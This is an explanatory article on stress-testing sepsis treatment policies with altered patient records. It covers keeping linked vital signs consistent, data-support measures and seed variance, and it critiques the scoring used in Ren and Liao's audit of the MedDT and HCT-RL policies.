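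Adding random noise can also produce impossible values. To test whether the policies overreacted to creatinine, Ren and Liao added noise with an SD of 0.5 z-score units at each of six time steps. If the pipeline standardised creatinine on its raw scale, with an SD of 1.3 mg/dL, the noise has an SD of 0.65 mg/dL. A patient with a normal creatinine of 0.7 mg/dL would then have a negative value at about 14% of steps, and about 60% of such patients would have at least one negative value across the six steps.

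### Keeping linked variables consistent

Some variables follow from others by definition. MAP is approximately

MAP = (systolic + 2 × diastolic) / 3,

where systolic is the highest pressure in a heartbeat and diastolic the lowest. A patient at 120/60 mmHg has a MAP of 80. With a heart rate of 90, the shock index (heart rate divided by systolic pressure) is 0.75. SOFA, the usual organ-failure score, adds a point for circulation when MAP is below 70, and more points for patients on vasopressors. The table shows what happens when the auditor sets this patient's MAP to 50.

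| | Original | MAP changed alone | Consistent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic/diastolic (mmHg) | 120/60 | 120/60 | 75/37.5 |
| MAP (mmHg) | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Heart rate | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Shock index | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| SOFA points for circulation, no vasopressor | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The middle patient is impossible, since mean arterial pressure (MAP) can't be lower than diastolic pressure. If MAP changes alone, a policy that relies on systolic pressure or shock index will also hardly respond, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that it ignores low blood pressure. In Ren and Liao's two blood-pressure scenarios, MAP falls either alone or with changes in heart rate and lactate, but they describe no matching change in systolic or diastolic pressure.

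One consistent version multiplies both pressures by 50/80. Another uses 90/30, which also gives a MAP of 50, with a shock index of 1.0. The wide gap between those two pressures is typical of widened blood vessels. The formula rules out contradictory values, but the auditor still has to choose which of the consistent patients to test.

The most reliable method is to change the measurements in the raw record and rerun the data preparation, so that every derived variable updates. For instance, the AI Clinician's preparation code, which is publicly available through Imperial College London's *AI Clinician* page, calculates the shock index and fills in a missing systolic, diastolic or mean blood pressure from the other two. If the auditor has only the finished inputs, they need a list of every input that depends on the altered one, including less obvious ones such as cumulative fluid balance,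 which depends on urine output.

### Variables that tend to move together

High lactate usually comes with more acidic blood. Three measurements describe this: pH, bicarbonate (the blood's main buffer against acid), and base excess, which is negative when there is too much acid. The first two are linked through the pressure of carbon dioxide in the blood, PaCO₂:

pH = 6.1 + log₁₀(bicarbonate / (0.03 × PaCO₂)).

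A patient with a bicarbonate of 24 mmol/L and a PaCO₂ of 40 mmHg has a pH of 7.40. Suppose lactate rises from 2 to 8 mmol/L. Each extra mmol/L of lactic acid uses up at most about 1 mmol/L of bicarbonate, so bicarbonate could fall to 18. At that level, pH falls to 7.28 if breathing doesn't change. Most patients who are able to breathe harder will do so, which might bring PaCO₂ down to 35 and pH back up to 7.33, with a base excess of about −7.

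A lactate of 8 with a pH of 7.40 is unusual but possible. Prolonged vomiting may have raised the patient's bicarbonate beforehand, or dialysis may be correcting the acid. The auditor can therefore change lactate alone, as long as they interpret the result as showing how the policy uses lactate when the other signs of acid are absent. A policy that relies mainly on pH to estimate severity may barely respond to this change, yet still recommend appropriate treatment for a real patient with high lactate and low pH. Ren and Liao list the assumption that biomarkers can be changed independently as a limitation of their audit.

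It's therefore worth changing lactate both alone and together with pH and bicarbonate. If the policy responds only when pH and bicarbonate change too, it probably relies on them. If it lowers the dose in both versions, the failure doesn't depend on an odd combination of inputs.

### A believable history

If a policy receives a window of past steps, the altered patient's history must be as believable as the current values. Suppose a patient's lactate over six 4-hour steps was 2.1, 2.0, 2.4, 2.2, 2.0 and 2.1 mmol/L, and the auditor wants a current value of 6. Each of the following changes creates a different patient.

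| Change | Lactate over 24 hours | Patient it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Last step only | 2.1, 2.0, 2.4, 2.2, 2.0, 6.0 | Sudden deterioration |
| Gradual rise | 2.1, 2.0, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 6.0 | Steady worsening |
| Add 3.9 throughout | 6.0, 5.9, 6.3, 6.1, 5.9, 6.0 | High all day, with normal variation |
| Replace every value | 6.0 at all six steps | High all day, with no variation |

Ren and Liao used the last of these, to represent a patient who stays in one metabolic state throughout the window. This can show how the policy responds to persistently high lactate, but not to rising lactate, which most doctors would find more alarming. In their creatinine test, the value varies too much. They added independent noise at each four-hour step, but real creatinine usually drifts over a day or more, so the jumps look like laboratory errors.

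The doses in the window still belong to the original patient, and leaving them unchanged can itself distort the policy's response.

### When the hospital took the measurement

Lactate appears in a record only when someone orders the test, and doctors order it more often for patients who worry them. Pradhan and colleagues found that each additional SOFA point was associated with a 10% higher rate of testing, so a patient who scores five points higher would have about 60% more tests. Hospital routine also affects testing, since patients with planned admissions had a 70% higher rate than others. Women had a 6% lower rate than men. Among patients with a lactate result on the first day, 60.2% had none on the second.

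Data preparation fills these gaps. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, carried the last known value forward and used the population average if there was no earlier value. The six lactate values in a window may therefore come from only one or two blood tests. If a test at 02:00 supplied the values for three steps, changing only the second value implies a blood test that never took place. Editing the raw result and rerunning the preparation would change all three.

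A flat series of six identical lactates looks like a single result carried forward for a day, which is common when nobody was worried enough to repeat the test. A policy could have learned to associate that pattern with stable patients and low doses. The problem is worse if the policy also receives the number of tests or a flag for filled-in values, because it would be strange not to repeat the test after a lactate of 8. The auditor can compare two versions of the patient with the same lactate, one with the original testing times and one with repeat tests. A large difference in dose suggests that the policy is responding to signs of the doctors' concern as well as to the lactate itself.

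### What reaches the policy

A valid change can still shrink or disappear before it reaches the policy. When a 4-hour step contains several readings, the AI Clinician's data preparation averages them. If two lactate readings are both 2 and the auditor raises one to 8, the policy receives 5. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) uses a sepsis simulator that records each vital sign only as low, normal or high, so a policy in that simulator can't respond to a fall from one low blood pressure to a lower one.

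In a clustered policy such as the AI Clinician, a change has to be large enough to move the patient to another cluster. Take a patient who is 3.0 units from the centre of their own cluster, in standardised variables, and 3.4 units from the centre of the next. Suppose the next centre's lactate is 2 SDs higher. If the patient's lactate rises by t SDs, the difference between the two squared distances becomes

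3.0² − 3.4² + 2 × t × 2 = −2.56 + 4t.

The patient changes cluster when this reaches zero, at t = 0.64. Lactate has an SD of 2.2 mmol/L, so this is a rise of 1.4 mmol/L. A patient who starts at 2.0 mmol/L therefore gets the same dose until lactate passes 3.4 mmol/L.

Clustering also hides how extreme a patient is. Liu and colleagues sorted their patients into 200 clusters and noted that an outlier joins the nearest cluster even if it differs greatly from most of the patients there. A patient with a lactate of 25 may therefore get a dose based on patients with a lactate of 7. The auditor should record the policy's actual input before and after each change. If the input hasn't changed, the result counts as "not tested", even when the expected response was no change.

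### Four ways to make the change

The simplest method changes one variable, updates any others that are defined in terms of it, and holds the rest fixed. Any change in the policy's output is then easy to attribute to that variable, but the altered patient may be unusual.

A joint change moves several variables by amounts the auditor chooses. In their second blood-pressure scenario, Ren and Liao lowered MAP from z = +1 to z = −2 and raised both heart rate and lactate from z = −0.5 to z = +2. With illustrative means and SDs, MAP falls from 97 to 43 mmHg, heart rate rises from 79 to 126, and lactate rises from 1.6 to 7.1 mmol/L. This is recognisable as worsening shock. The auditor can't tell from the joint change alone which variable affected the dose, and the straight-line path from mild to severe is an assumption.

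Another approach is to learn from the records how the other variables change when one does. Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, trained a generative model on over 300,000 patients and 400 million timeline entries. When they raised a patient's age, creatinine or C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation), the simulated timelines included more deaths in hospital, as clinical experience would suggest. Such a model can fill in dozens of variables without hand-written rules, but it reproduces the hospital's treatment habits along with the physiology. If very high lactate often preceded comfort care in the records, the model may generate a patient whose treatment is already being reduced. The test would then have built into it the pattern that the audit is trying to detect. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of models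 that simulate patients, also notes that a simulator can amplify bias if it is wrong.

A physiological model uses equations for the circulation instead. In the simplest version,

MAP = venous pressure + cardiac output × vascular resistance.

With a venous pressure of 5 mmHg, an output of 5 litres per minute and a resistance of 15, MAP is 80. If blood vessels widen so that resistance falls to 8, and the heart compensates by raising output to 5.6, MAP is about 50. It is also 50 if resistance stays at 15 and output falls to 3. The patient with widened vessels needs a vasopressor, while the one with low output may need fluid or an inotrope. To lower MAP using the equations, the auditor has to choose a cause, which the other methods don't require.

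| Method | What it can show | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One variable | How the policy uses that input | The combination is possible, even if rare |
| Joint change | Response to a recognisable illness | The auditor chose realistic amounts |
| Model of the data | Response to typical patients with the altered value | Past treatment habits do not distort the patient |
| Physiological model | Response to a specific cause | The equations fit septic patients |

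Most physiological models include only some of a policy's inputs, so the auditor still has to set the rest. For a first audit, it is usually best to change one variable at a time and add a few joint changes that a clinician has reviewed, because anyone can inspect how the auditor made these changes.

### Measuring distance from the training data

An altered patient can pass all these checks and still be unlike anyone in the training records. Comparing each variable with its observed range is a weak test, because a combination can be unheard of even when every value in it is common. The Mahalanobis distance takes correlations into account. If x is the altered patient, μ the average patient and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the variables vary together,

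D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

For two standardised variables z₁ and z₂ with correlation ρ, this becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

This example assumes that MAP has a mean of 79 and an SD of 18, systolic pressure has a mean of 122 and an SD of 24, and their correlation is 0.9. Of the two patients with a MAP of 50, the contradictory one, with a systolic pressure of 120, has a Mahalanobis distance (D) of 3.5, while the consistent one, with a systolic pressure of 75, has a D of 2.0. The consistent patient is closer to the data even though a systolic pressure of 75 is much rarer than one of 120.

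This distance works best when the data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud, so the auditor should first take the logarithm of skewed variables such as lactate. The average distance to, for example, the ten most similar training records doesn't require this shape. The auditor calculates this average for each altered patient and for real patients the policy never trained on. An altered patient who is farther away than 99% of those real patients is outside the data support, the region with enough similar cases. If the policy receives a window of steps, the comparison should cover the whole window, since an ordinary final step can follow an impossible history.

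The recommended treatment also needs support in the data. Liu and colleagues had 335,703 recorded transitions for 200 states and 30 treatments, an average of 56 for each of the 6,000 combinations, but the counts were very uneven. Septic-shock patients were a small part of the data but received most of the vasopressor, so some combinations had few cases or none. Their method marks treatments that doctors never gave in a state as unobserved. If doctors never gave a vasopressor to patients in the altered patient's cluster, the policy can't recommend one, whatever the patient's lactate level.

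An auditor can use the Wasserstein distance to compare a whole set of altered patients with the training data. For one variable, it is the average amount by which values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is useful for describing a test set, but a set with a small distance can still contain individual patients who make no sense.

It is better to label altered patients by their distance from the data than to exclude distant ones, because a deteriorating patient may be rare in the data but the most important to include in an audit. The auditor should report results inside and outside the data support separately, because a pass outside it can be misleading.

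### Pias and colleagues' 177,507 altered patients

The largest precedent for this kind of testing examined models that predict death instead of doses. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) tested models that use 48 hours of intensive-care data to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. They started with data from real patients, called seeds, who had survived and had vital signs in healthy ranges, then altered the data to make the patients sicker.

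The team generated nearly all of the 177,507 test cases from five seeds. In 7,075 cases, they changed one variable, stepping through its observed range and generating 48 hourly values with random variation at each level. They changed pairs of variables in 42,500 cases and larger groups in 126,950, using blood pressures, glucose, breathing rate, heart rate and temperature. In another 970 cases, they changed the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores a patient's eye, speech and movement responses.

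The last 12 cases came from three other seeds and a gradient search. The team calculated which small changes to a patient's record would most increase the error of an LSTM, a neural network that reads a time series in order. They made those changes and repeated the process until the patient was seriously ill. One vital sign worsened in nine of the cases, and three vital signs worsened in the other three. This method finds weaknesses nobody thought to look for, but it needs access to the model's internal calculations. An auditor who uses it on a treatment policy should also limit how far the altered patients can move from the data, or the search may find impossible patients.

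Two doctors estimated the risk of death for 18 cases, including all 12 from the gradient search. The team labelled the other 177,489 using published normal ranges, and counted a patient as a death if the altered values stayed in a critical range. The models therefore had to predict a high risk for these cases. The table gives the share each model got right.

| Model | One variable changed | Several variables changed | Gradient search |
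|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% | 4 of 12 |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% | 8 of 12 |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% | 4 of 12 |

The channel-wise LSTM processes each variable separately before combining them. Pias and colleagues report that the mortality models failed to detect 66% of the injuries. Many models responded to only one end of a variable's range, for instance to fast breathing but not to dangerously slow breathing. A transformer, a newer type of network, was more responsive than the LSTM but still missed very slow breathing and very high temperature.

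The altered patients' values stay within the range in the data, so they pass the check on units, although letting a vital sign stay at its most extreme recorded value for 48 hours in a row is generous. The combinations of linked variables are less convincing. The benchmark data also include mean arterial pressure (MAP), which the team did not change, so a patient could have critically low systolic and diastolic pressures and a healthy MAP. As described, the method also doesn't stop diastolic pressure from exceeding systolic pressure when both vary.

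The coma cases have a similar flaw. In one example, the LSTM predicted better odds for a patient with a severe injury than for one with a moderate injury. The severe case had the lowest possible eye and movement scores and the highest speech score. Such a patient wouldn't open their eyes or move, even in response to pain, yet could hold a normal conversation. Paralysis might explain the lack of movement, but very few patients would have this combination of scores.

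The labels are a larger problem for the single-variable cases. A patient with a high fever for two days and otherwise healthy values is ill, but most such patients would survive. A model that gives this patient a risk below the alert threshold of 0.22 may be right, yet its prediction counts as a miss. The detection rates therefore measure agreement with a rule about normal ranges. Only 18 cases have a doctor's estimate to support the label.

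The cases with several altered vital signs had an average Wasserstein distance of 33.4 from the training data, compared with 12.4 for ordinary test patients. Pias and colleagues also tested models of five-year survival in breast cancer. Cases with three altered variables were closer to the training data, at 9.8, and the model got at least 90% of them right. The team thinks this difference in distance may partly explain the difference in accuracy. They argue that the failures are unacceptable anyway because the cases represent conditions that could occur in real patients, though this argument holds only for the cases that could occur.

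A test of direction would avoid the doubtful labels, since it only requires the predicted risk to rise when the patient gets worse. In the paper's cases with six vital signs in their high critical ranges, risk rose in over 90% of cases for the channel-wise LSTM and in about two-thirds for the LSTM. For logistic regression, it fell in every case. Some of those patients may be contradictory, but a fall in every one of them is strong evidence of a fault. However, the cases came from only five seeds, with about 35,500 from each, so the results could depend heavily on those five people. An auditor would learn more about patients in general from 500 seeds with ten careful changes to each, even though there would be far fewer cases.

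### Testing recovery instead of deterioration

Qu and Färber (2026), in *Vital Trace*, tested changes that make patients better. Their system uses language models and 21 hand-written rules to predict whether an intensive-care patient will soon need a vasopressor, breathing support or kidney support, or will deteriorate in general. They used 1,000 stays from each of two databases and applied four changes:

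| Recovery | Condition | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Circulation | MAP below 65 mmHg | Set MAP to 75 |
| Lactate | Lactate rising | Mark the trend as stable and cap the value at 2.0 mmol/L |
| Kidneys | Creatinine high or rising | Reduce to 80% of baseline, but not below 0.8, and mark the trend as stable |
| Breathing | Oxygen saturation below 92%, or more than 24 breaths a minute | Set saturation to 95%, or breathing rate to 20 |

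The predicted risk should fall after each change. With the largest general-purpose model tested, it fell in 85.2% of checks on MIMIC-IV and 83.2% on the other database, eICU. Without the rules and the rest of the system, the same model's figures were 71.3% and 70.2%.

These changes use clinical units and move abnormal values towards common ones, so they are unlikely to produce impossible values. They also include the trend where the system receives one. However, the new values can still conflict with the rest of the record. A patient at 78/40 mmHg has a mean arterial pressure (MAP) of about 53. If the record still contains the original readings, setting MAP to 75 puts it almost level with the systolic pressure. If lactate was 6 and rising, a new value of 2.0 with a "stable" trend contradicts the earlier results, because a drop from 6 to 2 is a rapid fall.

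A complete test also covers deterioration. The auditor can run the four changes in reverse on stable patients, using the same thresholds and correcting the linked values each time. A system might lower its predicted risk when MAP rises from 55 to 75 but fail to raise it when a stable patient's MAP falls from 75 to 55, because the rest of the record differs.

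## Running and scoring the audit: two sepsis policies tested in 2026

At the American Medical Informatics Association's symposium in November 2026, Ren and Liao presented a method they call the Counterfactual Clinical Audit. When they applied it to two sepsis policies, the one with the better standard scores did worse on all three tests. An audit like this is easy to run but harder to score, because each test reduces thousands of dose changes to a single number, and a policy can score well while responding badly.

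### The policies and their standard scores

Ren and Liao used records of adult sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and followed the AI Clinician's data preparation. Each record is a series of 4-hour steps with 44 variables per step. A policy receives a window of six steps and returns continuous doses of fluids and vasopressor. Ren and Liao split the patients into separate groups for training (70%), validation (15%) and testing (15%).

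MedDT (Medical Decision Transformer) learned to reproduce the doctors' doses. Its inputs include the doses already given and the return-to-go, the total reward still to come in the patient's record. HCT-RL (Historical Causal Transformer) receives no past doses, and its training combines imitation with estimates of each dose's long-term value. Ren and Liao trained each policy five times with different random seeds, which set the network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Most of their published results come from the seed with the lowest error on the validation patients.

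MedDT imitated the doctors much more closely than HCT-RL did, with a mean squared error of 0.0098 against 0.0742. The square roots, 0.10 and 0.27, give a typical error in dose. Ren and Liao don't give the units, so a reader can't tell whether an error of 0.27 would matter to a patient. They almost certainly rescaled the doses, because no policy could predict fluids to within a fraction of a millilitre. *The Health Gym* (Kuo, Polizzotto and colleagues, 2022) lists the treatments in the AI Clinician's sepsis data as millilitres of fluid per 4 hours and micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute.

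MedDT's lead on estimated value is less certain. Fitted Q-evaluation gave it 65.29 ± 1.10 and HCT-RL 63.43 ± 0.84, but Ren and Liao don't explain the ± figures. If these are standard deviations across the five seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 to 3.3, and MedDT is ahead. If they are standard errors for one trained policy, the interval runs from −0.9 to 4.6, and the two policies could have equal value. Ren and Liao call the values comparable. They don't state the reward, so readers can't convert a value of 65 to a mortality rate. Even a real lead of 1.86 would be weak evidence, because *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (2024) found that random policies can outscore learned ones with some evaluation methods and rewards.

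Unlike HCT-RL, MedDT needs a return-to-go, which someone has to choose before each run. *ClinSDT* (2026), which describes another sepsis policy of this type, copies the value from the test patient's own record and keeps it fixed. Ren and Liao do not say how they set it, and the choice could affect the result. If a patient recovered, the copied value still describes a recovery after the auditor has raised lactate to 12 mmol/L, so MedDT may recommend what very sick patients received before they recovered. A patient who died has a low return-to-go, so the same lactate could produce a different dose. An auditor should repeat the tests with a high and a low return-to-go and report both results.

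The three tests together require 36 altered copies of each test window: one with noisy creatinine, 15 with different lactate levels and 20 with different blood pressures. Saving both doses for every copy lets the auditor calculate any score later without running the policy again.

### Random noise in creatinine

The first test checks whether doses stay steady when a supposedly irrelevant variable changes. Ren and Liao added the creatinine noise described earlier, with an SD of 0.5 z-score units at each step, and left all other variables unchanged. A policy's sensitivity is

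S = average of √((change in fluids)² + (change in vasopressor)²),

taken over the test set. Lower is better. MedDT had a sensitivity of 0.058 and HCT-RL 0.021.

Ren and Liao also report a relative score, which is 1 / (1 + S) divided by the best policy's value of 1 / (1 + S). That gives 96.5% for MedDT and 100% for HCT-RL. The best policy always gets 100%, however sensitive its doses are. The other scores depend on the units. If Ren and Liao had expressed the same doses in units a tenth of the size, the sensitivities would be 0.58 and 0.21, and MedDT's relative score would fall to 77% with no change in its behavior. Ren and Liao conclude that MedDT failed all three tests, but they set no failure threshold for S in this one.

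A policy that gives every patient 100 mL of fluid and no vasopressor has a sensitivity of zero, the best possible score, so low sensitivity is reassuring only if the policy also responds when it should. The auditor can check this by adding the same amount of noise to MAP and reporting both sensitivities. A policy that scores 0.02 for creatinine and 0.20 for MAP barely responds to creatinine noise but does respond to MAP, while one that scores 0.02 and 0.03 barely responds to either. HCT-RL is not a constant policy, since its doses changed in the other two tests.

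Creatinine is also a doubtful choice of irrelevant variable, since some doctors consider it when giving fluids, and some evidence supports them. Jorda, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Fluid management for sepsis-induced hypotension in patients with advanced chronic kidney disease*, reanalysed the CLOVERS fluid trial. Of the 196 patients with advanced kidney disease, 21.7% in the restrictive group and 39.4% in the liberal group died before discharge home by day 90 (hazard ratio 0.50, 95% interval 0.29 to 0.85). Among the other patients, 12.9% died in the restrictive group and 11.1% in the liberal group, a difference that could be due to chance. Jorda and colleagues planned this analysis after the trial and warn against basing treatment on it. Still, a policy that gives less fluid when creatinine is high may have learned something useful. S combines the two drugs, so it can't be used to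 separate a defensible cut in fluids from an unexplained change in vasopressor.

The noise was also large enough to matter clinically. The meta-analysis *Comparative Effectiveness of Fluid Resuscitation Strategies for Preventing Acute Kidney Injury* lists a creatinine rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours among the usual criteria for acute kidney injury. If the noise has an SD of 0.65 mg/dL, as in the earlier illustration, a patient whose true creatinine is stable has about a 37% chance of an apparent rise of 0.3 mg/dL or more from one step to the next. The catheter flag described earlier would make a cleaner test.

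### Lactate at fifteen levels

The second test produced the audit's main finding. Ren and Liao fixed lactate at all six steps at each of the 15 levels described earlier, from z = −2 to z = +5, the lowest of which are probably impossible. At each level ℓ, they calculated the average treatment intensity,

A(ℓ) = average of √(fluids² + vasopressor²),

and expressed it as a percentage change from the lowest level. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between lactate and intensity. For 15 levels without ties,

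ρ = 1 − Σd² / 560,

where d is the difference between a level's rank by lactate and its rank by intensity. If intensity rises at every step, ρ is +1, and if it falls at every step, ρ is −1. Ren and Liao counted a positive value as a pass. They took a negative value as a sign of "Toxic Mimicry", their name for copying harmful patterns from the records.

HCT-RL's intensity rose at every step, so its ρ was +1.00, and it ended about 10% above the starting level. MedDT's intensity fell to about 15% below the starting level at moderate to high lactate and partly recovered at the highest lactate levels, for a ρ of −0.67.

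A policy can have a perfect rank correlation (ρ) even if its response is negligible. For example, a policy that raised noradrenaline from 0.1000 to 0.1001 µg/kg/min in 14 tiny steps would have a ρ of +1. A policy that raised the dose from 0.10 to 0.16 over the first 12 levels, then lowered it by 0.001 at each of the last three, would have a ρ of only 0.96, although its response would be about 600 times larger. A p-value for ρ that treats the 15 levels as independent observations would also be wrong, because they all come from the same policy and the same patients.

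HCT-RL's response was small enough that a doctor might not notice it. The vasopressor dose rose 10% over the whole sweep, which is 0.01 µg/kg/min for a patient on 0.10. Part of that rise comes from the lactate levels a patient could not have. If the rise was even and the first two levels are impossible, only about 8.5% remains over the possible levels. HCT-RL's pass may still be acceptable, since the evidence reviewed earlier supports no more than keeping vasopressor from falling as lactate rises.

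#### Two drugs in one number

The larger problem is that treatment intensity combines fluids and vasopressor. Suppose that, in rescaled units, a policy raises fluids from 2.0 to 2.4 as lactate increases and cuts vasopressor from 1.0 to 0.5. The intensity goes from

√(2.0² + 1.0²) = 2.24 to √(2.4² + 0.5²) = 2.45,

a rise of 9.6%. The policy has halved the vasopressor, yet its score is almost the same as HCT-RL's.

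The opposite error is also possible. A policy that lowers fluids from 2.0 to 1.55 and raises vasopressor from 1.0 to 1.1 reduces the intensity by 15%, about as much as MedDT did. Such a policy gives a sicker patient less fluid and more vasopressor, which a doctor who favours restrictive fluids might well choose. Ren and Liao state in their abstract that MedDT reduced vasopressor as lactate rose, which could be true, but the published score can't show it.

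The scaling of the doses also determines how much each drug counts. For a patient on 500 mL of fluid and 0.20 µg/kg/min of noradrenaline, stopping the noradrenaline changes the intensity only from 500.00004 to 500 if the auditor measures fluid in millilitres. If the auditor uses litres, the intensity falls from 0.54 to 0.50, or by 7%. Standardising both doses avoids such extremes, but the relative weight of the two drugs then depends on how much doses varied in the training hospital.

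#### When the average hides a fifth of the patients

Even with a separate score for each drug, an average can conceal patients who respond the wrong way. Imagine 1,000 patients, each on noradrenaline at 0.10 µg/kg/min. When lactate goes from its lowest to its highest level, the policy raises the dose by 0.02 for 800 of them and cuts it by 0.03 for the other 200. The average change is

(800 × 0.02 − 200 × 0.03) / 1,000 = +0.01,

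a 10% increase. If every patient's dose changes in equal steps, the average rises at each of the 15 levels and ρ is +1. Meanwhile, a fifth of the patients have lost 30% of their vasopressor.

Statisticians call the average curve in this test a partial dependence plot. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues showed in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) that such a curve can hide large differences between individuals, and proposed drawing a separate line for each case. In the invented example, this plot would show 800 lines sloping up and 200 sloping down. The auditor could then check what the 200 patients have in common. If they all have a MAP below 65 mmHg, the policy is dangerous regardless of its average curve.

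Differences of this kind occur in sepsis policies. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, trained policies on 7,956 MIMIC-III patients and compared their recommendations with the doctors' treatment at different levels of severity. For patients with a SOFA score below 5, the policies were 5 to 7 times as likely to recommend a vasopressor as doctors were to give one. For the sickest patients, doctors commonly gave the highest doses of both vasopressors and IV fluids, but the policies rarely recommended them. Averaging over all patients would have partly hidden both errors, because they go in opposite directions.

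### Blood pressure alone and with other signs

The third test examines whether a policy gives vasopressor more urgently when other signs worsen along with blood pressure. Ren and Liao lowered MAP in ten equal steps from z = +1 to z = −2, in one scenario with heart rate and lactate at their recorded values and in the other with both rising as described earlier. This time the score uses only vasopressor. For each scenario, they fitted a straight line to the average dose and took its slope, β, as the change in dose per unit fall in MAP. The score is

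divergence = |β joint| − |β MAP alone|,

and a positive value is a pass.

On MIMIC-III, HCT-RL's divergence was positive and MedDT's was close to zero. Ren and Liao then ran both policies on MIMIC-IV without retraining. Across the sweep, HCT-RL's divergence ranged from 0.04 to 0.12 and MedDT's from −0.12 to 0. MedDT therefore recommended less vasopressor when heart rate and lactate rose as MAP fell than when MAP fell alone. This is clearer evidence of a fault than the lactate result because it concerns one drug and a recognisable pattern of worsening shock.

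The MIMIC-III result makes the lactate test harder to explain. MedDT's two slopes were nearly identical, so adding a large rise in lactate and heart rate barely changed how its average vasopressor dose responded to MAP. If high lactate alone caused a marked cut in vasopressor, the faster heart rate must have offset it. If lactate caused no such cut, much of the 15% fall in treatment intensity may have been in fluids. Separate curves for vasopressors and fluids would show which explanation is right.

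The formula is also flawed because it drops the signs of the slopes. Suppose a policy raises vasopressor by 0.02 for each SD that MAP falls alone, but cuts it by 0.06 per SD when heart rate and lactate worsen as well. Its divergence is 0.06 − 0.02 = +0.04, which counts as a pass even though the policy reduces the drug as the patient collapses. With signed slopes, the result would be −0.06 − 0.02 = −0.08. The auditor should use the signed version and check that neither slope is negative. The plotted curves would show this failure, but an automated check based on the formula would miss it.

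The ranges reported for MIMIC-IV come from a plot of the dose in the joint scenario minus the dose with MAP alone at each pressure, which is a different measure from the formula. The dose difference should vary across the sweep. At the healthy end, under the earlier illustrative conversions, the joint scenario has a MAP of 97 mmHg, a heart rate of 79 and a lactate of 1.6 mmol/L. That lactate is below the average of 2.7, so a policy that responds to severity should give no extra vasopressor there. HCT-RL's difference was positive even at that end. Unless the MIMIC-IV patients' own values were lower still, HCT-RL gave more vasopressor to the healthier version of the patient, which needs explaining even though the policy passed.

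A straight line is also a poor summary because it doesn't show at which pressures a policy raises the dose. With the same conversions, the ten levels of MAP are 97, 91, 85, 79, 73, 67, 61, 55, 49 and 43 mmHg, and only four of them are below 65. One policy might keep noradrenaline at 0.05 µg/kg/min down to a MAP of 67 and then add 0.05 at each lower level, reaching 0.25. Another might start near zero and add 0.021 at every level, reaching about 0.20. Both have the same fitted slope, but the second adds 0.11 between 97 and 67 mmHg, where the patient's pressure is adequate. Reporting the change above and below 65 separately would distinguish the two.

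### One seed, five seeds and a second database

Ren and Liao report results from all five seeds only for the creatinine test. The table compares these results with the single-seed figures in the text of their paper.

| Sensitivity to creatinine noise | MedDT | HCT-RL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, one seed | 0.058 | 0.021 | 2.8 |
| MIMIC-III, mean ± SD of five seeds | 0.060 ± 0.006 | 0.032 ± 0.008 | 1.9 |
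| MIMIC-IV, one seed | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 |
| MIMIC-IV, mean ± SD of five seeds | 0.062 ± 0.028 | 0.003 ± 0.003 | about 20 |

HCT-RL is the steadier policy in every row, so the ranking is sound. Its advantage on MIMIC-III is 1.9-fold, not the 2.8-fold the text suggests. Ren and Liao write that MedDT's sensitivity increased on MIMIC-IV. It rose from 0.058 to 0.10 in the chosen seed but barely changed across five seeds, from 0.060 to 0.062, so the five-seed results don't support the claim. The gap between the policies widened because HCT-RL's sensitivity fell tenfold.

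Ren and Liao attribute that fall to HCT-RL's reliance on the patient's physiology, but this does not explain why the policy should be much steadier on new data than on the data it learned from. One possible explanation is that HCT-RL rescales each step's inputs relative to one another, so a few extreme values elsewhere in the MIMIC-IV records could shrink the effect of the creatinine noise.

The published results for the lactate and blood-pressure tests all come from one seed. A hospital that plans to use one particular trained network needs to audit only that network. But Ren and Liao claim more broadly that MedDT's design leads to the failure, and a single example can't establish that. They also picked the seed with the lowest imitation error of the five, which may not be typical, since they argue that close imitation can hide bad behavior.

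The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed an anecdote. Lu and colleagues trained the same sepsis treatment algorithm repeatedly with different seeds, and so different starting weights. The resulting policies had similar estimated values and fluid recommendations, but their vasopressor recommendations differed substantially. Lu and colleagues regarded this variation as a reason for concern because the estimated values didn't show which policy was better.

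An interval across seeds shows how far a result might shift with more training runs. For five seeds,

95% interval = mean ± 2.78 × SD / √5.

This gives intervals of 0.053 to 0.067 for MedDT on MIMIC-III and 0.022 to 0.042 for HCT-RL, which do not overlap. On MIMIC-IV, MedDT's interval is 0.027 to 0.097, wide enough to include both a halving of its sensitivity and a rise of more than half. The multiplier of 2.78 comes from the t-distribution. With so few seeds, the more familiar 1.96 would make the intervals about 30% too narrow.

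Another option is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that bootstrap intervals were good with as few as ten runs per task, but it pooled results from many tasks. *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) found high failure rates with few seeds and warns against trusting the method blindly. The 2024 paper is the better guide for an audit of one policy design, which has only one task and so can't pool results across tasks. Ten seeds is a reasonable minimum for a claim about a training method, and the auditor should show the result for each seed.

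Counting the seeds that reverse their response to lactate also gives a lower limit on the true share that would do so. The lower limit of the 95% interval is 2.5% if one seed out of one reverses, 48% if five out of five do, and 69% if ten out of ten do.

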